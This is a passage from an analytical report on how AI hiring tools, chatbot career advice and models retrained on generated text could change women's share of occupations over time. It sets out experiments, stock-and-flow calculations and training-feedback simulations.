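Announcing the use of AI raised women's completion rate by 18 points and lowered men's by 13. The often-quoted effect of about 30 points is a difference-in-differences, the change from a 9-point gap in men's favor to a 22-point gap in women's. The rise in women's share of completed applications is less certain (p = 0.11). But even a much smaller effect on who applies would outweigh the 10% cut in the invented example.

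The effect came from what applicants believed about AI, since the researchers changed only the description of the evaluator. In a separate survey of 129 people in the US technology workforce, women were 12 points more likely to expect bias from a hiring team than from AI.

Such beliefs may vary between settings and over time. Avery and colleagues ran their experiment between November 2021 and February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (2026) reports the opposite result from a preregistered online experiment in which participants prepared applications and decided whether to submit them to people, a language model or a combination of the two. Involving a language model reduced applications, and the reduction was larger among women. Given these conflicting results, nobody can assume that announcing AI screening will bring in more women. The conflict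 doesn't prove that women have lost confidence in AI since 2022, because the decisions in the later experiment did not concern an ordinary job.

An extra interview step can also shrink the applicant pool, whoever evaluates the answers. Of the 726 people Avery and colleagues invited, 410 completed the interview. If women and men drop out at different rates, the mix of applicants changes before the model scores anyone.

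### What recruiters do with a recommendation

Employers often rely on human review to catch a model's mistakes. A 2024 survey by Resume Builder, cited in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. For that paper, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct biased recommendations. Their 528 online participants provided 1,526 usable screening trials. In each trial, participants had four minutes to read five resumes and choose three people to interview. Four of the five candidates were qualified. Two of those four were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. All the names were men's, so the experiment tested racial bias, not gender bias.

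The researchers simulated the AI recommendations, which let them control the size and direction of the bias. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

| Recommendations | Probability of choosing a white majority | White share of people chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 49.8% |
| Moderately favored white candidates | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Strongly favored white candidates | 90.4% | 63.5% |
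| Moderately favored the other group | 25.0% | 41.7% |
| Strongly favored the other group | 9.3% | 36.4% |

The middle column shows the published result, and the last column is calculated from it. Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, so the white share could only range from one third to two thirds. Strong bias toward white candidates raised the probability of a white majority by 41 points, but the white share of those chosen by only 14 points. The 41-point increase is evidence that people follow recommendations, while the 14-point increase is closer to an effect on occupational composition.

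When the bias was moderate, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations. Some people who called the recommendations poor or unimportant still shifted toward them. However, the trial without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could explain part of the difference. The qualified candidates were also deliberately similar, so participants had little reason to reject the model's advice. Professional recruiters choosing between less similar candidates would probably follow it less closely. In the invented example, if recruiters undid half of the tool's effect, women's share of the shortlist would fall by 0.24 points instead of 0.47.

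The same willingness to use a model's advice can reduce bias if the people using it are more biased than the model. In a second experiment, Avery and colleagues asked 507 people in the US technology industry to score applicants for the web-developer job from 0 to 100. Most had been involved in hiring, and the researchers told them their scores would help decide who progressed. Each evaluator saw two women and two men. The researchers randomly varied whether evaluators saw the AI tool's scores and whether they saw applicants' names.

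Evaluators who saw names but no AI scores gave men an average of 74.5 and women 71.6 (p = 0.03). The gap disappeared when the names were missing, which suggests it came from knowing the applicant's gender. When evaluators saw both names and AI scores, the gap was 1.1 points and not statistically significant. The AI tool scored women and men about equally, at 32 and 30.

This doesn't quite establish that AI scores closed the average gap. Chance alone can make the gap significant in one group and not in another, and the difference between the two gaps was not significant (p = 0.22). The evidence is stronger near the top of the distribution, where employers usually choose their shortlists. At the 90th percentile, the AI scores shifted the gap by 6.6 points in women's favor (p = 0.02). They also had a larger effect on evaluators who thought men were better web developers. Those evaluators scored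 women 5.6 points lower than men without the AI scores and 0.6 points lower with them.

Avery and colleagues then combined the two experiments in a simulation. Among applicants at the 90th percentile, women's share was 7.7 percentage points higher with AI than without it, an increase of 160%. At the median, the whole increase came from the change in who applied. Near the top, the evaluators' response to the scores mattered more. These figures describe simulated shortlists, and neither experiment measured the gender mix of the people hired.

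The order in which recruiters use a tool may also matter. Kaya (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analyzed a working recruitment platform and found that lists from human recruiters were fairer by gender than lists from AI alone. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves. A recruiter who only approves or rejects the suggestions can't find a qualified woman the model left out.

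### From an interview to a job

The largest experiment covered here that follows applicants into employment tested an AI interviewer. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, they randomized 67,056 eligible applications. They assigned 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and let the remaining applicants choose between the two. After the interview, every applicant who continued took a standardized test, and a human recruiter made the hiring decision.

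AI interviews raised the share of applicants who received an offer from 8.70% to 9.73%, an increase of 12%. They also raised the number who started work by 18% and the number still employed after a month by 17%. Applicants accepted offers at similar rates with or without AI interviews.

These results combine women and men, so they don't show whether the mix of hires changed. About 60% of applicants were women. If women and men had the same offer rate with human interviewers, women also received about 60% of those offers. With AI interviews, the 12% increase in offers could have left that share unchanged, raised it to 64% if all the extra offers went to women, or lowered it to 54% if they all went to men.

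Applicants may have found the AI interviews fairer. In a follow-up survey, 3.30% of those interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a person (p = 0.02). Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, and it measured applicants' perceptions, which may differ from how recruiters decided.

Recruiters also gave less weight to interview scores and more to the language test when AI had conducted the interview. If women and men differed in their average test results, this shift could change the proportion of women hired even if the interviewer treated everyone alike. An audit of the voice agent's questions would not detect that effect.

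### The process that the tool replaces

A tool that favors men can still increase the number of women hired. In the invented example, employers without the tool shortlist women and men at the same rate. Suppose their recruiters instead shortlist 17% of women and 20% of men, so women make up 22.1% of the shortlist. If a quarter of employers then adopt the same tool, which shortlists 18% of women, women's share rises to 22.3%. An audit would find the same bias against women in both cases, although the tool would lower their share in the first case and raise it in the second.

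As with AI-generated pictures and career advice, researchers therefore have to compare a hiring tool with what it replaces. Studies that do this disagree about which process is fairer. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) describes a field study by Pisanelli in which automated screening reduced the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two thirds compared with manual screening by recruiters. Kaya, however, found that recruiters produced fairer lists than AI alone. Both results can be right because the studies involved different tools and recruiters.

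Avery and colleagues also estimated how biased their tool could become before it did more harm than good. In their simulation, a 25% bias against women lowered their share below what it would have been without AI, but only at the very top of the distribution. This reassuring result depends on women still applying in greater numbers to an employer that uses a biased tool and on evaluators still trusting its scores, and a widely reported case of discrimination could change both.

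An overall average can hide differences between jobs, as in the audits of individual models. A fairness audit by Galdón-Clavell, summarized in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies in a semi-automated public employment service. The results showed parity overall but disparities by salary, by age and for combinations of characteristics.

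### When rejected applicants find jobs elsewhere

Even a perfect experiment at one firm would not measure the effect on an occupation, because a candidate rejected by one employer may get the same kind of job at another. Jabarian and Henkel note that applicants in their setting often apply to several recruiting firms at once. Some of the people who received an extra offer after an AI interview might otherwise have worked at another call center.

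Multiplying the invented example by 100 and treating each shortlist place as a job shows how this displacement affects the numbers. The employers with the tool hire 450 women instead of 500, along with 1,500 men. The other employers hire 1,500 women and 4,500 men, plus any of the 50 rejected women they create jobs for.

| Rejected women who find a job in the occupation | Women's share, employers with the tool | Women's share, other employers | Gap between employers, in points | Fall across the occupation, in points |
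|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 25.0% | 1.9 | 0.47 |
| Half | 23.1% | 25.3% | 2.2 | 0.24 |
| All | 23.1% | 25.6% | 2.5 | 0 |

As more of the rejected women find jobs at other employers in the occupation, the gap between the two groups of employers grows and the effect on the occupation shrinks. If all of them did, a researcher comparing the two groups would find a gap of 2.5 points even though the occupation's composition had not changed. The other employers are a poor comparison group because the tool has changed their hiring too.

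Displacement can happen even if no one creates extra jobs. If the employers with the tool hire 50 more men, some of those men may leave vacancies at other firms, which the rejected women can fill. Women and men would then swap employers within the same occupation. This could still harm the women if the other firms pay less, but the harm would not appear in figures for the whole occupation. If the rejected women take up different work or stop looking, the effect on the occupation remains.

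The same reasoning applies when AI helps women. Avery and colleagues point out that better recruitment could redistribute women among technology firms as well as draw more of them into the industry. An employer that attracts more female applicants by announcing AI evaluation may be taking them from its competitors. Del Carpio and Fujiwara studied spillovers for a similar reason, since a woman who answers a reworded advertisement might otherwise have answered another one on the same platform.

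How much displacement occurs depends partly on whether employers make independent decisions. Suppose a person applies for five jobs and has a 20% chance of being shortlisted for each. If the decisions are independent, the chance of being shortlisted at least once is 67%. If the chance for each job is 18% instead, it is 63%, so a 10% disadvantage with each employer shrinks to about 6% over the whole search. But if all five employers use the same model and it gives the applicant the same result every time, the extra applications don't help, and the disadvantage stays at 10%.

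Evidence from early adopters may be a poor guide to what happens when most employers use similar tools, because rejected applicants have more alternatives while adoption is low than they would if the same model screened them everywhere. To measure this effect, researchers would have to follow applicants after rejection and record both their next occupation and their next employer. Linked employment records like those in Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study could provide that information if employers also supplied lists of the applicants they rejected.

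## Why effects through education and staff turnover arrive late

Official figures on occupational composition count everyone who works in an occupation, and most of those people got their jobs years ago. Economists call this total the stock, and the people who join in a given year the flow. AI-assisted screening can change the flow within months, but the stock changes only as new workers replace those who leave. Advice to students takes longer to have an effect, because students may need years of education before they join the flow.

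### How quickly new hires change a workforce

If an occupation stays the same size, women's share of it changes from one year to the next according to

s(t+1) = (1 − h)s(t) + hf,

where s is women's share of the stock, f is their share of hires, and h is the number of hires in a year as a fraction of the stock. The formula assumes that the people who leave resemble the stock, so departures alone don't change women's share.

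In the invented hiring example, a biased screening tool lowered women's share of hires by 0.47 percentage points, from 25% to 24.53%. Suppose that women also made up 25% of the existing workforce and that h is 10%. After one year their share of the stock is

0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 24.53% = 24.95%,

a fall of about 0.05 points. After n years the fall is 0.47 × [1 − (1 − h)ⁿ], which gives only 0.19 points after five years, even though the tool has affected hiring at full strength throughout.

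Turnover varies widely between occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' career guides list projected yearly openings for each occupation. Dividing these by current jobs gives a turnover rate, h, of about 10.6% for truck drivers (*Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*) and about 2.8% for physicians (*Physicians and Surgeons*).

| Years since hiring changed | Fall among hires, in points | Fall in the stock if h = 10% | Fall in the stock if h = 2.8% |
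|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

If 10% of an occupation's workers are replaced each year, half of the effect on new hires shows up in the whole workforce after six or seven years, but if only 2.8% are replaced each year, this takes more than 24 years.

In this formula, h should include only people who are new to the occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not count a move between employers within an occupation as an opening, because the move leaves another job in that occupation vacant. Suppose trucking firms replace half their drivers every year, but four out of five replacements come from other trucking firms. Then h is 10%, and a researcher who used 50% would greatly overestimate how quickly the stock changes.

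The assumption about leavers is often wrong. In 2025, 24.3% of active US physicians were 65 or older, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026). Women's share of the profession rose from 36.3% in 2019 (Becker's Hospital Review, *More women are becoming physicians*) to 39.2% in 2025, or about 0.5 points a year. With an h of 2.8% and women as half of new physicians, the formula gives a rise of only 0.3 to 0.4 points a year. A likely reason is that retiring physicians are disproportionately men, which can raise women's share for years without any change in who enters.

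Recent hires may also leave at a different rate from other workers. If nobody hired since the screening tool arrived left within five years, the stock in the example would fall by 0.24 points instead of 0.19. If recent hires left first, it would fall by less than 0.19.

Demographers call this slow replacement demographic inertia. *The Effect of Demographic Inertia on Increasing the Percent of Women* (2024), which projects the gender makeup of two university departments, cites an older calculation from Current Population Survey data. According to that calculation, Black men would have needed 60 years to approach equal status with whites and 140 years to reach it if the same rates had applied to both groups from then on.

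### From a career idea to an occupation

Students also take time to enter an occupation, which adds to the delay from the slow change in the stock. Truck drivers often take a course of three to six months, followed by several weeks of on-the-job training. Physicians typically need a bachelor's degree, four years of medical school and three to nine years of residency (paid hospital training). The table gives approximate dates for two people who asked ChatGPT about careers soon after its release in November 2022 and started training at the first opportunity.

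| Step | Truck driver | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Career idea | January 2023 | January 2023, in the last year of high school |
| Choice of subject | Truck-driving course | College courses from autumn 2023 |
| Qualification | April to July 2023 | Bachelor's degree in 2027, medical degree in 2031 |
| First job in the occupation | Summer 2023 | Residency from 2031 |
| End of training | Autumn 2023 | 2034 to 2040 |

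The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists residency as on-the-job training, so the second person could first appear in labor statistics as a physician in 2031. Someone already in college in January 2023 could become a physician sooner, but a four-year medical course that began that autumn would still end in 2027. The statistics for 2026 therefore include almost nobody who chose medicine on a chatbot's advice, so the lack of a visible effect on physicians is not evidence that the advice has no effect.

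Specialty choices can change sooner, because students make them near the end of medical school. These choices affect the gender balance of each specialty. In 2025, women made up 67.2% of US pediatricians but only 7.0% of orthopedic surgeons, according to the AAMC.

Even after the first affected students graduate, the makeup of the workforce as a whole will change slowly. Suppose chatbot advice lowers women's share of new physicians by 2 percentage points from 2031 onward. If new physicians make up 2.8% of all physicians each year, women's share of all physicians would be about 0.3 points lower by 2036, 13 years after the first chatbot conversations.

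The delay also makes it harder to connect an effect with the model that caused it. People who become physicians in 2031 may have acted on advice from a 2023 model, while people who become truck drivers that year may have used a 2030 model. Comparing the 2031 workforce with the bias of 2031 models would match many workers with models they didn't use when choosing their occupation.

### When students began to ask

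Many students started using chatbots for these decisions well after ChatGPT's release. In a survey of more than 5,000 US high school students in October and November 2025, 46% used AI in their college search, up from 26% that spring, according to *Nearly Half of High School Students Now Use AI in College Search* (2026) by EAB, a company that advises colleges. If the oldest of these students entered college in autumn 2026, they will finish four-year degrees in 2030. People who graduate before then chose their colleges when fewer students used AI to do so.

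Effects on younger children will take longer to appear in the workforce. Nearly three-quarters of US children have used a chatbot by age 13, according to Common Sense Media survey data reported in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026). A 13-year-old in 2026 who later studies medicine would probably start residency in about 2039.

General use says little about career advice, however. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 64% of US teenagers used chatbots in autumn 2025, mostly to search for information or get help with schoolwork. Surveys that ask about education and careers are more useful:

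- In the United States, 35% of college students use AI daily or weekly for career advice, according to Gallup.
- In Britain, 48% of AI users in a survey by UCAS, the university admissions service, had used it to explore higher education. That is about 43% of everyone surveyed. UCAS's *The Role of AI in Student Decision Making* (2026) ranks recommendations of universities and courses second among the topics they explored, and careers fourth.
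- In China, companies including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu launched AI agents in June 2026 to help with university applications, as Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Turn College Admissions Into Latest AI Battleground* (2026) reports. They were competing for the 12.9 million people who took that year's entrance exam.

Students who ask AI for advice may not follow it. Only 10% of AI users in the UCAS survey trusted AI to make important decisions. Among those who used it to explore higher education, 8% said they would be likely to drop a university from their shortlist after a negative response from AI, compared with 48% after a bad open day. In EAB's survey, 18% of students said they had already ruled out a college because of information in AI-generated search results. The surveys used different questions in different countries, but people may also underestimate how much a source influences them.

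In EAB's survey, 43% of students also said AI would influence the career they pursue. But many may have been thinking of the jobs AI will replace or create, which could change their plans even if they never asked a chatbot for advice.

### Whether women and men get different advice

Some audits find that models steer women and men toward different subjects. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) tested which universities and courses language models recommend to people with different profiles, and found that the models steered men toward engineering and women and transgender people toward social policy. Women and transgender users still received many social-policy suggestions when the prompt emphasized a strong engineering background. Llama's and Gemma's recommendations also matched men's stated interests better than women's.

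By contrast, *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) used questions from real users and found no large, systematic bias toward either gender. Some individual answers did differ; for example, some of the careers suggested to women were less competitive than those suggested to men.

These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* tested how much information the answers contained. Equally detailed answers about nursing and engineering could score the same, although they would send students to different occupations. The null result is therefore reassuring about how much information women receive, but much less so about which careers a chatbot suggests. In the career-essay experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a neutral assistant suggested male-dominated careers equally often for women and men, so different advice for each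 gender is not inevitable.

An audit can state the user's gender in every prompt. A real student may never mention it, but a chatbot that stores earlier conversations might infer it from them. One girl aged 16 or 17 told UCAS she had asked, "Based on everything you know about me, where should I apply for university?" An audit that starts a new conversation each time would miss any effect of that history.

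Advice can also affect people after they enter an occupation. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* found that models placed more weight on flexibility, caregiving and well-being when advising women on job negotiations, and more on pay, mobility and advancement when advising men. Such advice could change who leaves a job, whereas the stock-and-flow formula assumes that leavers have the same gender mix as the workforce. The direction of the effect is hard to predict, because a woman who negotiated flexible hours might stay longer, while one who was passed over for promotion might leave.

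### The missing link to real choices

No published study appears to have followed people from gender-biased AI advice to their later courses or occupations. The closest completed experiment covered here tested AI-guided career reflection. Soh and colleagues ran it first with students and then with a larger online sample, and *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyzes data from it. Some participants reflected on their careers over four days in conversation with GPT-4o, while others did the same activities in a written journal. The GPT-4o group ended the program less committed to their career plans.

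This is evidence that talking to a model can make people less certain about their career plans. However, the outcomes came from questionnaires about career identity, and participants answered the last one a month after the program. A participant who had become less certain about engineering by then could still graduate as an engineer.

Researchers have registered several trials that come closer to real decisions. *Can AI Guidance Improve University Programme Decisions?* describes a Danish trial that randomly assigns people to a chatbot or to ug.dk, the Danish education guidance website that applicants might otherwise use. Among other outcomes, the trial will measure how certain participants are about their first-choice program. Hertweck et al. (2026), in *AI and Study Choice*, plan to use a chatbot to interview students across Germany and give some of them personalized guidance, then measure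 whether the guidance changes students' beliefs about their educational futures.

*Adapting to AI*, a trial planned at a large US state university from April 2026 to April 2036, will link students' survey answers to administrative records. The treatment is information about how AI has changed various occupations, so the trial won't measure the effect of biased advice. But a trial of biased advice might take just as long to show what students went on to do.

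### Indicators that respond sooner

Researchers can look for an effect at each step on the way into an occupation, before its whole workforce has changed. The earlier the step, though, the less reliably it predicts who will eventually do the job.

| Indicator | When it could respond | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stated career plans | Within days | Students often change their minds |
| Applications | Within about a year | Some applicants don't get a place |
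| Course enrollment | Within one or two years | Some students drop out or enter other occupations |
| First jobs | Soon after the course ends | Some people leave the occupation early |

Women make up a much larger share of new medical students in the US than of active physicians. They were 57.2% of medical school applicants and 55.0% of new students in 2025, according to AAMC's *U.S. medical schools enroll record number of students in 2025*, and first outnumbered men among enrolled students in 2019. By March 2026, they had also become a slight majority of residents and fellows from US medical schools, according to *Women's History Month* (2026) from ACGME, which accredits US residency programs. Yet they made up only 39.2% of active physicians in 2025. Enrollment correctly indicated the direction of change early on, but it would have been a poor estimate of the profession's composition several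 years later.

These effects are also easier to trace in medicine than in most fields, because a medical degree leads fairly directly to one occupation. A business degree can lead to many, so a fall in women's share of business students might come years before a fall in their share of financial managers, or might never cause one.

Enrollment can be a good indicator even when many students drop out, as long as the dropout rate is the same for everyone. Suppose 100 women and 100 men would normally start a course, and 60 of each would enter the occupation. Chatbot advice then persuades 10 of the women to study something else, so women's share of the students falls from 50% to 47.4%. If 6 of those 10 would have entered the occupation, 54 women and 60 men now do so, and women's share of entrants also falls to 47.4%.

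But the women who follow the advice may be those least committed to the course. If only 2 of the 10 would have entered the occupation, 58 women and 60 men now enter it, and women's share of entrants falls by 0.8 points to 49.2%, instead of falling by 2.6 points. Measuring stated plans could exaggerate the effect even more, because some students who tell a researcher they have changed their minds would still enroll in the same course.

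To find out how much of an early change lasts, researchers would have to save the advice when students receive it, then follow the same students through their applications, courses and first jobs. This could take a year or two for a truck-driving course. For medicine, students advised in their last year of high school in 2026 would not start residency until about 2034.

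## Whether the effect returns to the training data

If AI-assisted hiring lowers women's share of an occupation, the loop closes only when that change affects what later models learn. This can happen indirectly, when people write about and photograph the changed workforce and developers collect the new material for training. AI output can also enter the next corpus directly, as when someone publishes a generated job description or picture of an engineer and a developer's web crawler copies it. The direct route doesn't require any change in hiring, so models could become more skewed over several generations while employment stayed the same.

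Evidence for the short route doesn't establish the long one, although their effects could look alike in labor statistics. If the short route made each model more skewed than the last, employers and students would see increasingly biased output. Women's share of the occupation might then fall faster each year, as it could in a closed loop, even if no model had learned anything from the change in employment.

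### Whether text follows the workforce

*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg et al., 2018), the best-known evidence on the long route, compares gender associations in a century of text with census figures on who held each job. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, learned from the words that appear around it. Subtracting the average list for words such as "man", "he" and "husband" from the average for "woman", "she" and "wife" gives a gender direction. Researchers can measure how closely "nurse" or "carpenter" points in that direction, on a scale from −1 to 1.

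According to *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* (Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues, 2022), occupations with a larger share of women had more female associations in an embedding trained on Google News. The correlation was strong, but it left at least half of the variation between occupations unexplained. The paper also describes how the general male bias of occupation words declined over the twentieth century as women entered those occupations.

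The historical result is closer to the long route because it follows change over time, but it doesn't show whether the workforce changed the text or the text changed the workforce. Writers may have described the workforce they saw. Stories and advertisements that showed women as doctors may also have encouraged women to study medicine. Or wider access to higher education may have changed both the text and the workforce. Two series that move in one direction for most of a century will correlate whether or not they are connected, and comparing them by decade gives only about ten data points.

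A more informative test would check whether text changed most for the occupations that women entered fastest, and whether it changed before or after they entered. A correlation also doesn't measure how much text changes in response to employment. Text could follow the workforce very closely and still shift by only a tenth of a point for each point of change in employment, which would make the loop's gain small.

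Text may not simply mirror the workforce. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* uses 82 language corpora from Wikipedia and 75 from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It measures whether male words are closer than female words to words about careers, mathematics and science. The result suggests that other features of a society influence its text, but it doesn't contradict Garg and colleagues, because it doesn't measure occupation shares. Writers also choose whom to mention, so a local newspaper may write more about the town's first female firefighter than about her twenty male colleagues.

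### How slowly new text outweighs old

A training corpus contains text from many years, so it reflects a change in the workforce even more slowly than the workforce reflects a change in hiring. Suppose employers in an occupation with 10% turnover adopted the hypothetical screening tool five years ago. Suppose also that a developer now trains a model on 20 years of text, with the same amount from each year, and that the text describes each year's workforce perfectly.

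| Where the change appears | Fall in women's share, in points |
|---|---|
| People hired since the tool arrived | 0.47 |
| Workforce after five years | 0.19 |
| Text published during those five years | 0.12 |
| The whole 20-year corpus | 0.03 |

If the last five years supplied half of the corpus instead of a quarter, the fall would be 0.06 points. A developer could speed up the long route further by giving recent pages more weight. But a page crawled in 2026 may contain much older text, such as a biography from 2009 or a novel from 1890.

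AI-written text slows the long route too. A chatbot writing about financial managers in 2026 draws on associations from older text, and its output then enters the next training corpus alongside descriptions of the current workforce. If AI wrote a quarter of the new text about an occupation, and its output did not yet reflect a change in employment, the new text as a whole would reflect only three quarters of that change.

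### From Dolma to OLMo in 220 occupations

Researchers need access to both a corpus and a model's output to see how much of the corpus's skew reaches the output. Thaler and colleagues had both for the open corpus Dolma and the OLMo 7B models. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted gendered words in the same sentence as the job title. They then gave three versions of the model 23 prompts under four sampling settings and collected more than three million responses.

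Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%. Women were less represented in the corpus than in the US workforce, so its text differed from labor statistics before any model was trained on it.

The base model's output correlated strongly with the corpus, but women's share was even lower in the output in most sectors. Instruction training largely reversed this. The table shows women's share in the output minus their share in the corpus, in percentage points.

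| Occupations | Base model | Trained on example answers | Also trained on preferred and rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Computer and mathematics | −5.7 | +18.5 | +46.6 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |

On average, the corpus and the model in the last column were equally far from an even gender split, both scoring 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 0.5. But the corpus mostly leaned male while the model mostly leaned female, so a researcher who looked only at the average score would wrongly conclude that training had passed on the skew unchanged.

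The smaller differences in the table are uncertain because of how the researchers counted. *Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of 1,255 books from 34 countries, also counts gendered words near job titles, and notes that this method would count "he went to the doctor" as a male doctor. If a corpus mentions men more often, such sentences make most occupations look more male than they are. Thaler and colleagues also counted the corpus sentence by sentence but classified each model response as a whole, discarding responses that mentioned both genders. That difference in method could partly explain a gap of five points, but it could not explain a gap of 50.

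For the loop, the strong correlation in the base model suggests that a change in the corpus could reach later models. However, like the sorting that the hiring audits found, it comes from comparing occupations at one time, not from following a change. The correlation was also only low to moderate after instruction training, which suggests that the models people actually use would respond less. (Post-training shifted OLMo 3 toward women as well, as Gadhia and colleagues found.)

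The same results complicate the short route. Instruction-trained chatbots, not base models, probably write most of the AI text on the web. If they resembled the version of OLMo in the last column, their text would shift the next corpus toward women in most occupations, and much more in science than in construction.

### Training models on their own output

Nobody can observe model output returning directly to training data across the whole web, so researchers simulate the process by training a model, generating data with it, training the next model on those data, and repeating. The results depend heavily on how much human data the researchers keep in the training set.

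Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained chains of image models on faces and colored digits. None of the images concerned occupations. In chains trained only on generated images, the smaller gender group eventually disappeared from a set of celebrity faces. In another set of faces, the balance of groups survived, although the pictures deteriorated. They concluded that it is hard to predict which group will dominate.

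A group can disappear from the training data by chance. Suppose women appear in 10% of a model's pictures of carpenters, and the next model learns from 20 of these pictures. There is a 12% chance that none of the 20 shows a woman. In that case, unless it has other data, the next model has no examples of women as carpenters. Real training sets are far larger, but they may still contain few examples of a small group in a rare occupation.

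Wyllie and colleagues also trained models on an equal mixture of generated and original data, which greatly slowed the deterioration. They resampled the original half so that its mix of groups and labels followed the previous classifier's predictions, to represent people withdrawing from a system that treated them badly. This resembles the long route, but the researchers built the response into the simulation, so it isn't evidence that real workforces respond this way.

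A later experiment did use occupations. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then retrained it five times on biographies it had generated. In one set of runs, each generated biography began with 30 tokens (words or parts of words) from a human-written one, so human text made up a little under half of the total. In the other, the model was given three human-written examples and generated the whole biography.

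The researchers measured how accurately each model chose a person's profession from two options, such as nurse and physician, when given a real biography. The score in the table summarizes the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies. A higher score means a larger gender gap.

| Round of retraining | Human openings kept | Written entirely by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 13.2 |
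| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic text consistently amplifies bias. The runs with human openings fit that conclusion, as nurses became easier to recognize if they were women and professors if they were men. In the runs without human openings, however, the gap rose and then returned almost to its starting point. By the last round, that model identified 72% of professions correctly, down from 80%, and a model that makes more mistakes about everyone can have a smaller gender gap. When the researchers started each round from a fresh copy instead of the previous model, the gap ended at 17.9 with human openings and 18.9 without them.

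So keeping more human text did not reliably keep the gap smaller. The experiment used one model with half a billion parameters, and it mainly measured recognition of a profession, not how often the model portrayed women in it. The results are reasonable evidence that the short route can increase occupational bias, but they don't reliably indicate how large the increase would be in a commercial system.

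A simple calculation shows why the amount of human text should still matter. Suppose human-written text always portrays women as 40% of an occupation, and every model portrays them as 6 points less than its corpus does. If AI writes a fraction *a* of each new corpus, the output eventually settles below the human figure by

6 / (1 − *a*) points.

| AI-written fraction of the corpus | Women's share in the output once it settles |
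|---|---|
| 0 | 34% |
| 0.24 | 32.1% |
| 0.5 | 28% |
| 0.75 | 16% |
| 1 | Falls until no women remain |

This is the loop-gain formula with *a* in place of *g*, but the loop runs only between models and their training data. If chatbots portray women more often than the corpus does, the same process raises women's share instead, and if they match the corpus, nothing accumulates. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto reached the related result that when a model's predictions become later training data, amplification depends closely on whether its outputs behave like samples from its training distribution. A model trained on data with 40% women would meet that condition if it showed women 40% of the time, but would fail it if it always gave the most common answer and so showed only men.

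### How much of the web AI now writes

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of eligible web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, which developers also use for training data. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that, which implies a share of about 11% in January 2025.

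Estimates for new pages can be much higher. A 2025 study by Ahrefs, a marketing software company, reported AI content in 74% of new web pages, according to the study's title as cited in *DeGenTWeb* (2026). This doesn't necessarily conflict with lower estimates for the web as a whole, which still includes many older pages. The estimates also come from different samples and detection methods. For American newspapers, Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from summer 2025 that detected AI use in roughly 9%.

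Every such estimate depends on a detector's errors. On web pages from before 2022, which should contain almost no AI text, the main detector in the Common Crawl study wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. It caught about 72% of AI-written texts in English tests but only 36% in other languages. A basic correction is

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

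Suppose the detector flags 30% of pages. If all the pages are in English, the true share is about 38%. If all the pages are bilingual, and the detector catches AI text equally well, the true share is about 3%. Visokay and colleagues use a more complex version of this correction and a second detector for pages with English text. They expect the remaining error to make their estimate too low, partly because the two detectors tend to miss some of the same AI-written pages.

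For the short route, 24% is still not the value of *a*, because it includes pages that AI merely edited. If a woman asks a chatbot to polish her professional biography, the page still describes a woman in the same job. The figure is also a share of pages rather than of text about occupations, and it doesn't cover pictures. AI text is also unevenly spread across the web. It appeared on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages, and on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites but 11.6% from the most connected ones. A corpus built mainly from universities and major institutions would therefore contain much less AI text than one built from small business websites.

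### Why the same test fails for commercial models

Developers of leading commercial models generally don't release their training data, so outsiders can measure a model's output but can't count how often engineers were women in the text it was trained on. Thaler and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect similar biases in closed corpora. They may be right about the existing skew, but researchers can't use that expectation to find out whether the skew has changed in a new corpus.

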